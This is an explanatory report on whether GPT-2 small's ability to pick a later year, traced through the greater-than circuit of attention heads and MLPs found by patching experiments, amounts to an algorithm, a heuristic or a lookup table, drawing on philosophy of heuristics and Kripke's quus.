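# Whether a language model's narrow number skills are algorithms or heuristics

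## What is the question, and what must a reader know about language models to follow it?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Some language models can also do small numerical tasks that nobody set out to teach them. One well-studied case starts from an unfinished sentence: "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32, because a war cannot end before it begins. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, puts most of its probability on such numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to the company's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*.

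GPT-2 small's skill carries over to some sentences about other subjects, such as price ranges, where it also gives larger numbers a higher probability after the prompt states the lower end. But when the prompt is "17YY is smaller than 17", with any two digits in place of YY, the model repeats YY, even though the task requires the same comparison. Neither memory nor a general ability to compare numbers easily explains both results, since remembered sentences about wars should not help with prices and a general ability should not fail because the wording changed.

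There are three candidate explanations of what the model has learned. It may have memorised associations between particular inputs and particular outputs. It may have learned heuristics, simple rules that give right or nearly right answers over a limited range of cases. Or it may have learned an algorithm, a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its domain.

Researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone whether a model uses an algorithm or heuristics, because a good set of heuristics can give the same answers as an algorithm on every prompt anyone has tried. They therefore look inside the model, and their findings are hard to understand without some knowledge of its parts.

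### Tokens, layers and logits

GPT-2's input is a series of tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Frequent strings get their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. The year 1732 is two tokens, "17" and "32", while 1700 is frequent enough to be one. The prompt about the war stops after "17" so that the natural next token is the last two digits of the end year, and the whole comparison has to happen within one prediction.

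The model turns each token into a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small) and keeps one list for each position in the text. The lists then go through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 per layer. At the final "17", a head spreads a fixed amount of weight over that position and all earlier ones, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. If nearly all the weight is on "32", the head brings information about the start year to the end of the sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes heads in the same model that copy a name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a few heads at the last word put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy the name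 to that position, where the model predicts the next word.

An MLP transforms only the information at its own position, so the MLPs at the final "17" can't use the start year until an attention head has brought it there.

Each of these components adds its output to the list of numbers at its position rather than overwriting what came before, so the list is a running sum of the original token and everything the components have contributed so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Earlier components affect later ones through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own.

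After the last layer, the model converts the running sum at the final position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is three points higher is about 20 times as probable. The conversion from running sum to logits is linear, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore apply it to the output of a single component to see which tokens' logits that component raises or lowers, a technique called the logit lens.

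### What a neuron in an MLP does

Each MLP in GPT-2 small consists of 3,072 neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading them that later studies of arithmetic have adopted. A neuron has two lists of numbers, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The key works as a pattern detector: the better the incoming information $x$ matches it, the more strongly the neuron activates. The neuron then adds its value to the running sum, multiplied by the strength of the activation. If we leave out constant terms, the output of the whole MLP is

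$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is a function that mostly suppresses negative matches. Training fixes both lists, so the value is the same whatever the prompt.

The algebra is not controversial, since it only writes out a matrix multiplication one neuron at a time. The empirical claim is that the keys match patterns a person would recognise. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted a pattern. One neuron responded to text that broke off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", which is similar to the sentence about the war. However, the students saw only the texts that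 activated each neuron most, which is little evidence of what a neuron does when it is moderately active.

The evidence on the output side is more mixed. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the token that the neuron's value raised most was the actual next word of the text that activated the neuron most. This share is small, though far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, and it was close to zero in the lower ten layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examined 120 neurons in GPT-2 itself. Annotators could connect 37% of the most strongly raised tokens to some concept, against 16% for random lists of numbers. One neuron raised "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that reading neurons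 this way gives results almost as interpretable as those from a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train to split a model's signals into readable parts.

Because a neuron's value is fixed, its activation changes how strongly it raises or lowers each number's logit, but not the boundary between the raised and lowered numbers. For example, a neuron might add 0.5 to the logits of 41 to 60 and subtract 0.5 from those of 10 to 30 for each unit of activation. At an activation of 2, the logit of 45 rises by one point and that of 20 falls by one. At an activation of 4, both effects double. Such a neuron cannot by itself favour years above 32 in one sentence and years above 71 in another. To do that, the model has to add up the effects of many neurons in proportions that depend on the start year.

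MLPs normally add up the contributions of many neurons. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A narrow task usually depends on only part of a model. Researchers call this part a circuit, meaning a small set of connected components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for picking "Mary" over "John" that uses 26 of the model's 144 heads. They used patching, which means running the model on one prompt while replacing an internal signal with the corresponding signal from a different prompt, then checking whether the output changes.

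An invented model with three components illustrates this. Head A brings the start year to the final position, MLP B uses what A brings, and MLP C does something else. The score is the logit of "45" minus the logit of "20". When the war starts in 1732, 45 is a possible end year and 20 is not, so a good model should score high. When the war starts in 1701, both are possible, and the score should be much lower.

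| Component | Adds to the score, start year 1732 | Adds to the score, start year 1701 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0 |
| MLP B | 7 | 1 |
| MLP C | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2 |

If the model runs on the 1732 prompt but C is given its output from the 1701 prompt, the score falls from 10 to 9, so C hardly matters. Patching B the same way lowers the score to 4. Patching A lowers it to 3, a larger drop than A's own contribution of 1 would suggest, because B then receives the wrong start year and its contribution also falls from 7 to 1.

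Path patching separates those effects by replacing a signal along only one route. If we replace only what A sends directly to the logits, the score is 9. If we replace only what A sends to B, the score is 4, so most of A's effect on the score comes through B.

This suggests that A and B form the circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the performance survives when only the circuit works normally. With C patched, the score is 9. With all three components patched it is 2, and the full model scores 10. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, subtract the fully patched score from both of the others before dividing, which gives

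$$\frac{9-2}{10-2} = 87.5\%$$

Hanna and colleagues simply divide the circuit's score by the full model's, which would give 90% here. So percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

If the circuit were B alone, A and C would be patched, the score would be 2 and the faithfulness would be zero, even though B makes the largest contribution in the table. A reverse test patches the circuit and leaves everything else alone. Patching A and B gives a score of 3, so the rest of the model cannot do the task without them.

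The replacement signal determines what an experiment tests. If it comes from a prompt that differs only in its start year, it preserves whatever the model has represented about wars, centuries and the fact that a year comes next, so any change in the output must come from the start year. Wang and colleagues mostly switched off parts of the model by replacing their outputs with averages over many prompts. Setting a component's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on its usual level. When the researchers disabled the heads that normally copy the name, other heads copied it instead, which does not happen in the invented model. Patching one component at a time can therefore make it look less important than it is.

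### Why researchers intervene

An easier way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as the start year, from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, but the model may not use it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows, in an image model that counts squares and rectangles, that the layers where a probe reads the count well may not be the ones where changing the signals affects the model's answer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the image that contained an object, but replacing the signals there with those from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing the signals in the same parts of the image could change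 the answer from 1 to 2.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a similar gap in very small models (two layers, one head per layer) that match nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, but erasing that information barely affected accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 1.4. In further experiments, the depth information played some part in steering the attention link, so it would be too strong to call it unused.

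Language models can also give a wrong answer when the right one is recoverable from their internal signals. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered incorrectly, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

Patching avoids this problem because it measures a change in the model's own output. It shows that the output depends on a component, but not what kind of rule the component carries out. Hanna and colleagues point out that their own circuit could be a lookup table, in which attention heads deliver the start year and the MLPs raise the probability of the years they have memorised as larger. Such a table could score as high on faithfulness as an algorithm.

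## What separates a memorised answer, a heuristic and an algorithm?

The usual definitions of an algorithm do not exclude lookup tables, although most people would say that a lookup table is not an algorithm. Hanna and colleagues make the same assumption when they warn that their circuit might be a lookup table.

### Algorithms and stored answers

Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* introduces algorithms with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive integers, $m$ and $n$. The method divides $m$ by $n$. If the remainder is zero, $n$ is the answer. If not, it replaces $m$ with $n$ and $n$ with the remainder, and divides again. For 119 and 544, the remainders are 119, 68, 51, 17 and 0, so the answer is 17. The remainder shrinks every time, so the method always stops.

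Knuth says an algorithm must meet five conditions. It must stop after finitely many steps on every permitted input, and each step must be precise. Its inputs must come from a specified set, and its outputs must have a specified relation to them. Its operations must be basic enough for a person to carry out exactly with pencil and paper.

A table could list every pair of two-digit numbers in which the second is larger. Looking up a pair is finite, precise and easy to do on paper, so the table meets all five conditions. No one could write out such a table to replace Euclid's method, which works on all positive integers. But for a domain as small as the two-digit numbers, the definition also needs to require uniformity, meaning that the same steps handle every input, instead of a separate provision for each.

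In this report, an algorithm is a finite, uniform procedure that gives the right answer for every input in its stated domain. A memorised association is a stored link from one particular input to one output, and it does not help with any other input. A lookup table is a collection of memorised associations.

"Algorithm" can also mean, more loosely, any set of instructions that fixes what to do at each moment. Chow (2011), in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that in this sense the contrast between heuristics and algorithms would be meaningless for computer programs. The same is true for language models. A computer runs GPT-2 by executing a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so every answer, right or wrong, comes from an algorithm in the loose sense.

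### Heuristics

In computer science, a heuristic is usually a process or rule that leads to a practical solution, though not necessarily the best one. Fonseca Patrón cites a 1985 article by Romanycia and Pelletier for this definition.

Chow borrows an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Readers could work out "The boat the sailor the dog bit built sank" from its grammar, but they seem to take a shortcut. Boats sink, sailors build boats and dogs bite, so the words fit together in only one sensible way. The shortcut is much less help with "The boy the girl the man knew wanted to marry left in a huff", which has a similar structure, because any of the three people could have done any of those things.

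The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a more favourable view of heuristics. He cites Einstein, who, according to McCarty's *being heuristical* (2019), used the word for an idea that is useful but incomplete because our knowledge is limited. Gigerenzer and his colleague Daniel Goldstein studied a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger: if you have heard of only one of them, choose that one. The rule compares two populations without using numbers, and it works because people hear more about large cities. *Simple Heuristics*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how people use the size of a reward to estimate their chance of getting it, since large rewards tend to be less likely than small ones. On this view, a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment. A language model's environment is its training text, where a rule that works on the usual sentences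 can be very successful without being correct in general.

Chow objects to the usual definition of a heuristic as a procedure that does not guarantee a correct answer. Most real problems, such as whether to take a job, have no procedure that guarantees one, so any method people used on them would count as a heuristic and the term would be uninformative. He prefers to define heuristics as procedures that aim for a good enough result, need few cognitive resources and exploit the way information is organised. His objection seems right for job offers but is weak for two-digit comparison, where a guaranteed method exists. Chow accepts that the usual definition makes sense for such problems.

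The guaranteed method also takes little computation, so the usual reason for using a heuristic doesn't apply. Chess players need heuristics because the algorithm Knuth mentions for determining whether White can always win would take so long that we will never know its answer. Comparing 45 with 32 doesn't require a heuristic. If GPT-2 small uses heuristics for this, the reason is probably its training or what its layers represent easily.

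A heuristic is a simple rule that gives a right or nearly right answer in a limited range of cases, with no guarantee outside that range. Whether a rule is a heuristic depends on the domain. For example, "compare the tens digits and ignore the units" is right for all 9,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers whose tens digits differ, so it is an algorithm for those pairs but a heuristic for the full set of 10,000.

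### One comparison done three ways

Suppose the task is to find every number from 00 to 99 that exceeds YY, the last two digits of the start year.

**A table.** The table has 99 entries for 00, 98 for 01, and so on down to one for 98 and none for 99:

$$99 + 98 + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 4{,}950$$

When YY is 32, the answer consists of the 67 entries from 33 to 99. If someone deletes the entry pairing 32 with 45, no other entry in the table replaces it, even though the entries for 44 and 46 remain.

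One algorithm for finding the larger of two numbers from 0 to 99 compares the tens digits first, then compares the units if the tens are the same. It relies on memorised facts, such as 4 being larger than 3. There are 45 pairs of digits in which the second is larger, and those 45 facts are enough to decide all 4,950 pairs of different numbers. The tens digits decide $45 \times 100 = 4{,}500$ of the pairs and the units decide the other $10 \times 45 = 450$. An algorithm can therefore be built on memorised associations, as long as it reuses them.

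A threshold detector with threshold $t$ fires when YY is at least $t$, and then suppresses every output up to and including $t$. Suppose there is one for every number from 00 to 99. When YY is 32, the detectors from 00 to 32 fire, and together they suppress only the outputs from 00 to 32. The result is exact for any start year, because the detector at YY suppresses YY and everything below it, and no detector above YY fires.

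Each detector is a crude rule on its own, but the full set of 100 never makes a mistake. The detector at 20, for example, removes 00 to 20 for any start year from 20 onwards and does nothing for earlier ones. Lenat, in *Heuretics*, lists pruning implausible options as one of the three main uses of heuristic rules, and each detector does this.

If only the detectors at 00, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 remain, the highest one that fires when YY is 32 is the one at 30, so 31 and 32 wrongly get through. The number of wrong outputs always equals the last digit of YY, so there are none for 30, two for 32 and nine for 39. Over all start years, that makes 450 mistakes in 10,000 pairs, an accuracy of 95.5%.

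| Method | Stored items for two digits | Stored items for three digits | Mistakes in the 10,000 two-digit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 4,950 pairs | 499,500 pairs | 0 |
| Tens, then units | 45 digit facts | 45 digit facts | 0 |
| Detector at every number | 100 detectors | 1,000 detectors | 0 |
| Detector at every ten | 10 detectors | 100 detectors | 450 |

The coarse detectors' mistakes are easy to miss. If all the numbers they let through are equally probable, 97% of the probability is on valid years when YY is 32, because 67 of the 69 numbers are valid. When YY is 98, they let through nine numbers and only 99 is valid, so 11% of the probability is on valid years. A researcher who tested only start years ending in zero would find no mistakes. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are less tidy than these detectors, but the example shows how crude rules can combine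 to produce an answer that is precise, or only appears to be.

### Why correct answers do not settle it

The table, the digit method and the full set of detectors give the same answer for each of the 10,000 pairs, so no test of their answers on these pairs could tell them apart.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery. The three exact methods are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Running any of them on paper instead of in a neural network would change only the implementation. The coarse detectors differ from the exact methods at the computational level,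 because they perfectly compute something else, the set of numbers above the last multiple of ten that YY has reached.

In algebra too, different procedures can compute the same function. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) represents expressions as diagrams of additions and multiplications. It calls these diagrams circuits too, but they show the steps of a calculation, not parts of a trained network. The expressions $x(y+z)$ and $xy+xz$ always have the same value, but the diagram of the first needs four connections and that of the second needs six.

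A language model's probabilities might reveal more than a list of permitted numbers would. Suppose each detector that fires lowers the logits of the outputs it suppresses by one point. When YY is 32, the logit of 32 falls by one point and that of 00 by 33, so the probabilities fall steadily below the start year. This pattern would be a reason to suspect detectors, but a table could store the same probabilities.

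Researchers face a different problem when they have not tested every input. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. He invents an operation called "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum this person has ever done fits both plus and quus, so their past answers do not show which rule they were following. The two rules give different answers for 68 and 57: plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

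Kripke asked what could make it true that someone *means* plus. He argues that their dispositions cannot, because those are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. We can study GPT-2's arithmetic without settling what it means, so only the more modest point matters here, that finitely many correct answers fit many rules. If researchers test 90 of the 100 start years and find every answer correct, each of the remaining ten could still be paired with any of $2^{100}$ sets of permitted outputs, so $2^{1000}$ rules fit the results.

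Almost all of those rules are absurd, but some rules in the style of quus are quite reasonable. One is "Give a larger number after a sentence about a range, and otherwise repeat the number." This rule fits GPT-2 small's answers about wars and prices. It also fits the model's answers to "17YY is smaller than 17", which greater-than does not fit.

Testing every input removes doubts like Kripke's, and this is easy for any one sentence because there are only 100 start years. But it does not show which procedure the model uses, which is why philosophers of mind could imagine a machine that holds a normal conversation entirely by lookup. To investigate the procedure, researchers can look inside the model or try prompts on which the candidate procedures would give different answers.

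### One scale or several?

Memorised answers, heuristics and algorithms differ in more than how many inputs they cover. A memorised association covers one input, a heuristic covers some and an algorithm covers all of them, but a complete table of memorised associations also covers every input without being an algorithm. The coarse detectors replace the table's 4,950 entries with ten rules, but they make mistakes that the table does not. Which of the two is closer to an algorithm depends on whether we care more about coverage or compression, and there are at least three other things we might care about.

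**Range of inputs covered.** Ito and colleagues define algorithmic generalisation by how often a model $M$ gives the same answer as the true function $T$ on test inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}[M(x) = T(x)] > 1 - \varepsilon$$

The model learns only from training examples, which must include every basic element and every operation that appears in the test. In the strong version, the inequality must hold for every valid split of the inputs into training and test sets, with a uniformly small error $\varepsilon$. The result depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. On randomly chosen pairs, the coarse detectors pass if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and fail if it is 0.01. On pairs with the same tens digit, they are right only 55% of the time.

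**Compression.** A procedure much smaller than the table has captured some regularity in it. The most general measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the answers, but no computer can calculate it for every case. Ito and colleagues prefer circuit measures, partly because anyone can count connections, though someone still has to choose what to count. A short description in a paper does not show that the network's own procedure is short. A single sentence describes all 100 detectors, but a network with 100 separate detectors has to learn each of them.

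**Uniformity.** The digit method uses the same few steps for every pair, so a single fault can affect many pairs. Losing the fact that 4 is larger than 3 causes errors on 110 pairs, 100 in which the tens digits are 4 and 3, and ten in which the tens digits match and the units digits are 4 and 3. Deleting one entry from the table, or one detector from the full set, causes an error on only one pair.

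Each detector needs a way to establish that YY is at least its threshold $t$. GPT-2 receives the start year as a single token, "32", not as a 3 followed by a 2. A detector at 30 could store a list of the 70 tokens from "30" to "99". If all 100 detectors worked that way, their lists would have 5,050 entries in total, more than the table. Alternatively, an earlier part of the network could turn the token into a quantity that grows with the year, and every detector could compare that quantity with its own threshold. Other tasks, such as comparing prices, could use the same quantity. Both designs would produce identical outputs, but the network with the shared quantity would have learned something about the order of numbers that the lists do not contain.

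A language model has to identify which operation to apply from the wording of the prompt. Textbook algorithms don't include this step, because anyone who uses Euclid's method has already decided to look for a greatest common divisor. A model could compare numbers perfectly and still overgeneralise, by applying the comparison to prompts that call for a different operation, or fail to apply it where it belongs.

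*The Nature of Heuristics*, a report from the Xerox PARC research centre, suggests that heuristics are powerful because a rule that is useful in one situation is likely to be useful in similar ones. But two prompts for a language model can require similar arithmetic even when their wording differs, as with the sentence about the war and "17YY is smaller than 17".

In *Do Heuristics Exhaust the Methods of Discovery?*, the philosophers Jantzen and Davis also use several features to define a heuristic. A method counts as one if it has enough of eight features, which include the lack of a guarantee and being a rule of thumb. They argue that some algorithms for making scientific discoveries have none of the eight, so not every algorithm is a heuristic. Their list comes from work on discovery and search and does not neatly match the dimensions above, but it is another reason to doubt that one scale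 is enough.

The single scale works better when the domain is infinite. No table can cover all the whole numbers, so a method that is always right has to be compressed and reuse its steps, which means that coverage and compression go together. With only 100 start years, they do not have to, and a model could reach perfect accuracy by any of the routes above.

### Every input size

One proposal defines an algorithm as a single finite description that provides a fast circuit for each of the infinitely many input sizes. A circuit here is a diagram of a calculation, with a separate diagram for two-digit numbers, three-digit numbers and so on. The proposal requires a single description because otherwise someone could build the right answers into each diagram.

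The diagrams also have to stay reasonably small, because speed alone does not exclude tables. A short program could print the correct table for any number of digits, and a lookup can be quick. Each extra digit makes the table about a hundred times larger and the full set of detectors ten times larger, but adds only one comparison to the digit method. Knuth makes a similar point about time, saying that a useful algorithm needs a reasonable number of steps, not merely a finite number.

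Taken literally, the proposal would mean that no fixed network contains an algorithm, because a trained network is one circuit rather than a family of them. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and the small version has 12 layers however hard the problem is. Euclid's method repeats its division more than a million times for some huge inputs, and a network of that depth could not carry out those steps one by one in a single prediction.

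That seems too strict, because a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display would also fail, and most people would still say that it adds. One reasonable defence is that its design extends to nine digits with one more copy of a part it already has. We can apply the same test to a network by asking whether more of the same machinery would let it handle longer inputs, which depends on the mechanism inside it.

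Researchers often test for length generalisation. According to Ito and colleagues, most studies train a model to add or multiply small numbers and then test it on larger ones, while others increase how many numbers are in the sum. Success is good evidence that the model hasn't just memorised its training examples, but failure is harder to interpret, because a model might have learned a sound procedure and have too few layers to complete it.

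The end-year task can't be made longer, because the prompt supplies the century and the answer is always two digits. Whether GPT-2 small has an algorithm for the task therefore depends on the stated domain, which has to specify the wording of the prompts as well as the numbers. The model might have an algorithm for sentences about how long something lasted, but "17YY is smaller than 17" is a counterexample if the domain is every prompt that calls for the comparison.

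## How does GPT-2 small pick a later year?

Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with the template "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year within it. They used FrameNet, a database of word meanings, to compile a list of 120 nouns for things that can have a duration, such as a dynasty, a pilgrimage, a coma or a slump.

Hanna and colleagues excluded multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century because GPT-2 treats each as a single token. The token "17" followed by "00", for example, would never have appeared in its training data. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt had at least one right answer and one wrong one. That left start years beginning with 11 through 17 and ending in 02 through 98.

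For the main test, Hanna and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts, each with a random noun and year. They describe the pool of years slightly differently here, as 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899. The model's average probabilities rise sharply for years just after the start year, stay high for 15 to 20 years and then fall. They suggest that the fall reflects how long such events usually last in the training text. The model therefore does more than compare numbers, since a pure comparison would make 33 and 99 equally likely after a start year of 32.

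They scored the model in two ways. If $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit end year $y$, then

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

GPT-2 small's average probability difference is 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. Probabilities add up to 100%, so the invalid years together receive at most $(100 - 81.7)/2 \approx 9.2\%$ on average.

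A model that always predicted 99 would have a perfect probability difference without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness, however, would be zero for every start year except 98. GPT-2 small's cutoff sharpness averages 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The model spreads its probability over many years, so even a sharp cutoff can produce a low average. If 16 years shared all the probability equally, each would have only about 6%.

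The model's most likely end year was valid every time, and 98.6% of its top five were. When the prompt stopped before the end year's century, the model gave at least 89% of its probability to valid continuations.

### Following the start year through the model

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. They took the replacement signals from prompts that were identical except that the start year ended in 01. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the replacement prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally favours years above 41 will then favour years above 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 41, so the probability difference will fall.

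The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first patched only the direct route from each attention head and MLP to the logits, one component at a time. They used a smaller set of 490 prompts because the method is slow. The components that mattered most were MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and one attention head, a9.h1 (head 1 in layer 9). Layers are numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last.

Hanna and colleagues then looked for the components that bring the start year to these MLPs. They patched components only along paths through MLP 11, then only along those through MLP 10, and so on. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 mostly on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and on head a9.h1, which can feed it because the heads in each layer run before the MLP. MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

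The circuit therefore has four MLPs and, according to the original paper's text, seven heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, count eight heads. Two of the original paper's figure captions also name heads a7.h11 and a8.h10, while its text lists a7.h10 and a8.h11. The captions are probably wrong, since an appendix describes a7.h11 as outside the circuit.

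At the last position, the heads in the circuit put much of their attention on the start year. Read with the logit lens, their output raises the logit of YY above every other token's. If the war began in 1732, the heads push the model towards 32, which is a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues think the later layers use this spike to identify the year to exceed, and the patching results support them, because the MLPs fail without it.

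The MLPs turn the spike into a range. For each start year, MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above it. MLP 11 does much the same, but only for about the next 50 years, which in effect limits how long the event can last. MLP 8's output is mostly concentrated around YY itself, like the heads' output, and has no 50-year cutoff.

Patching each MLP's direct route to the logits separately from its routes through later MLPs shows how they divide the work.

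| Component | Fall in performance, direct route patched | Fall in performance, routes through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

The comparison does not happen in any single place. MLP 8 mainly prepares information for later MLPs, MLP 9 both prepares information and changes the answer, and MLP 10 mainly changes the answer. MLP 11 is the last, so it cannot act through a later MLP.

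An appendix extends the circuit back to the input. MLPs 0 to 3 and three first-layer heads process the start-year token before the later heads copy information from its position.

### How much of the skill the circuit explains

In their main test of the circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the normal prompts only through its routes and fed the rest of the model signals from the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%. They describe this as 89.5% of the full model's score, which was 81.7%, but the division gives 89.0%. The cutoff was slightly sharper than in the full model, at 8%. When they included the early layers in the circuit and patched more of the model, the probability difference was still 71.5%.

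They then did the reverse, giving the circuit the 01 signals and everything else the normal prompts. The probability difference fell to -36.6%, so the rest of the model can't do the task by itself. The score is negative rather than zero, probably because the last position now receives the signal for a start year of 01. The model then favours the years soon after 01, which are wrong for most of the real start years.

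This matters for faithfulness, because zero is not the score of a model that has lost the start year. If that score is close to -36.6%, the formula used by Nikankin and colleagues would give

$$\frac{72.7 + 36.6}{81.7 + 36.6} \approx 92\%$$

Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits did very badly if they broke every path from the start year through the heads and MLPs to the logits. Among the rest, circuits did better the more components they shared with the original, and the MLPs made the most difference.

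Patching with prompts ending in 01 changes how strongly the heads attend to the start year as well as which year they copy, because the heads put rather little weight on the start year when it is 01. When Hanna and colleagues also patched the signals that determine where the heads attend, performance fell by 15% relative to the original circuit. They treated attention as a side issue and focused on what the heads copy.

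*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three stricter tests to six published circuits, and the greater-than circuit failed all three. The first requires that a circuit be as likely to outscore the full model on a random prompt as to be outscored by it. The failure is unsurprising, since the circuit averages 72.7% and the full model 81.7%. The second requires that the circuit contain everything relevant to the task, so that the performance left after its removal is unrelated to the full model's. The third checks whether any of the circuit's connections could be removed without much effect.

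These tests are hard to pass. Two circuits that researchers had written into models by hand passed all three, but none of the four found in trained models did. Shi and colleagues add that the four are still far from random parts of a model. The greater-than circuit seems to contain most of the mechanism and some unnecessary connections, but to leave out some relevant information.

Identifying which components belong to the circuit doesn't establish what each one does. Earlier researchers had described a head in another model as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it gave that token the most weight in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. The greater-than heads could likewise behave differently in text unrelated to dates.

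### The layout of the years

The circuit could still be a lookup table, or its MLPs could use a shared quantity that grows with the year. If they do, that quantity should be visible in their inputs.

Hanna and colleagues examined the signals entering the MLPs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of number lists varies most. They used 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, and plotted the signals along the two main directions. The years increased clockwise around the plot. The output of a7.h10, an attention head in the circuit, had the same layout, but the output of a7.h8, a head outside the circuit, did not.

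This order already exists in the lists of numbers that GPT-2 assigns to the year tokens before the first layer, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads only need to fit that cluster into the order and move the information to the end of the sentence.

A general comparison would need an ordered layout, but GPT-2 small does not seem to depend heavily on one. When Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions they had found, the model's performance hardly changed. They then used LEACE to erase all the information about YY that a linear probe could read from the heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, a much smaller drop than patching the circuit causes.

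The MLPs may be using information about the year that a linear probe can't read. Neurons that respond to particular years or groups of years could work without any overall order, which would be closer to a lookup table. Some information may also reach the MLPs by other routes. The LEACE result is only a probability difference, and a model that favoured late years whatever the start year could also do well on that measure. Measuring cutoff sharpness would have helped to rule this out.

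The ordered layout is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm. It appears in the right places, but the model keeps most of the skill when the layout is removed.

### Inside MLP 10

To see how an MLP produces the cutoff, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct route from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits. Most had almost no effect on the score. The researchers ranked the rest by how much patching them changed the score and examined the top ones.

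As expected from their fixed values, no single neuron compares the two years. Individual neurons follow cruder rules:

- The third most important neuron does nothing for start years from about 10 to 50, but has a distinct pattern of effects for the others.
- The fourth raises late end years whatever the start year is.
- The tenth lowers all the end years when the start year is in roughly the last ten of the century. Few valid answers remain at that point, so lowering every year probably helps by moving probability away from the many invalid ones.

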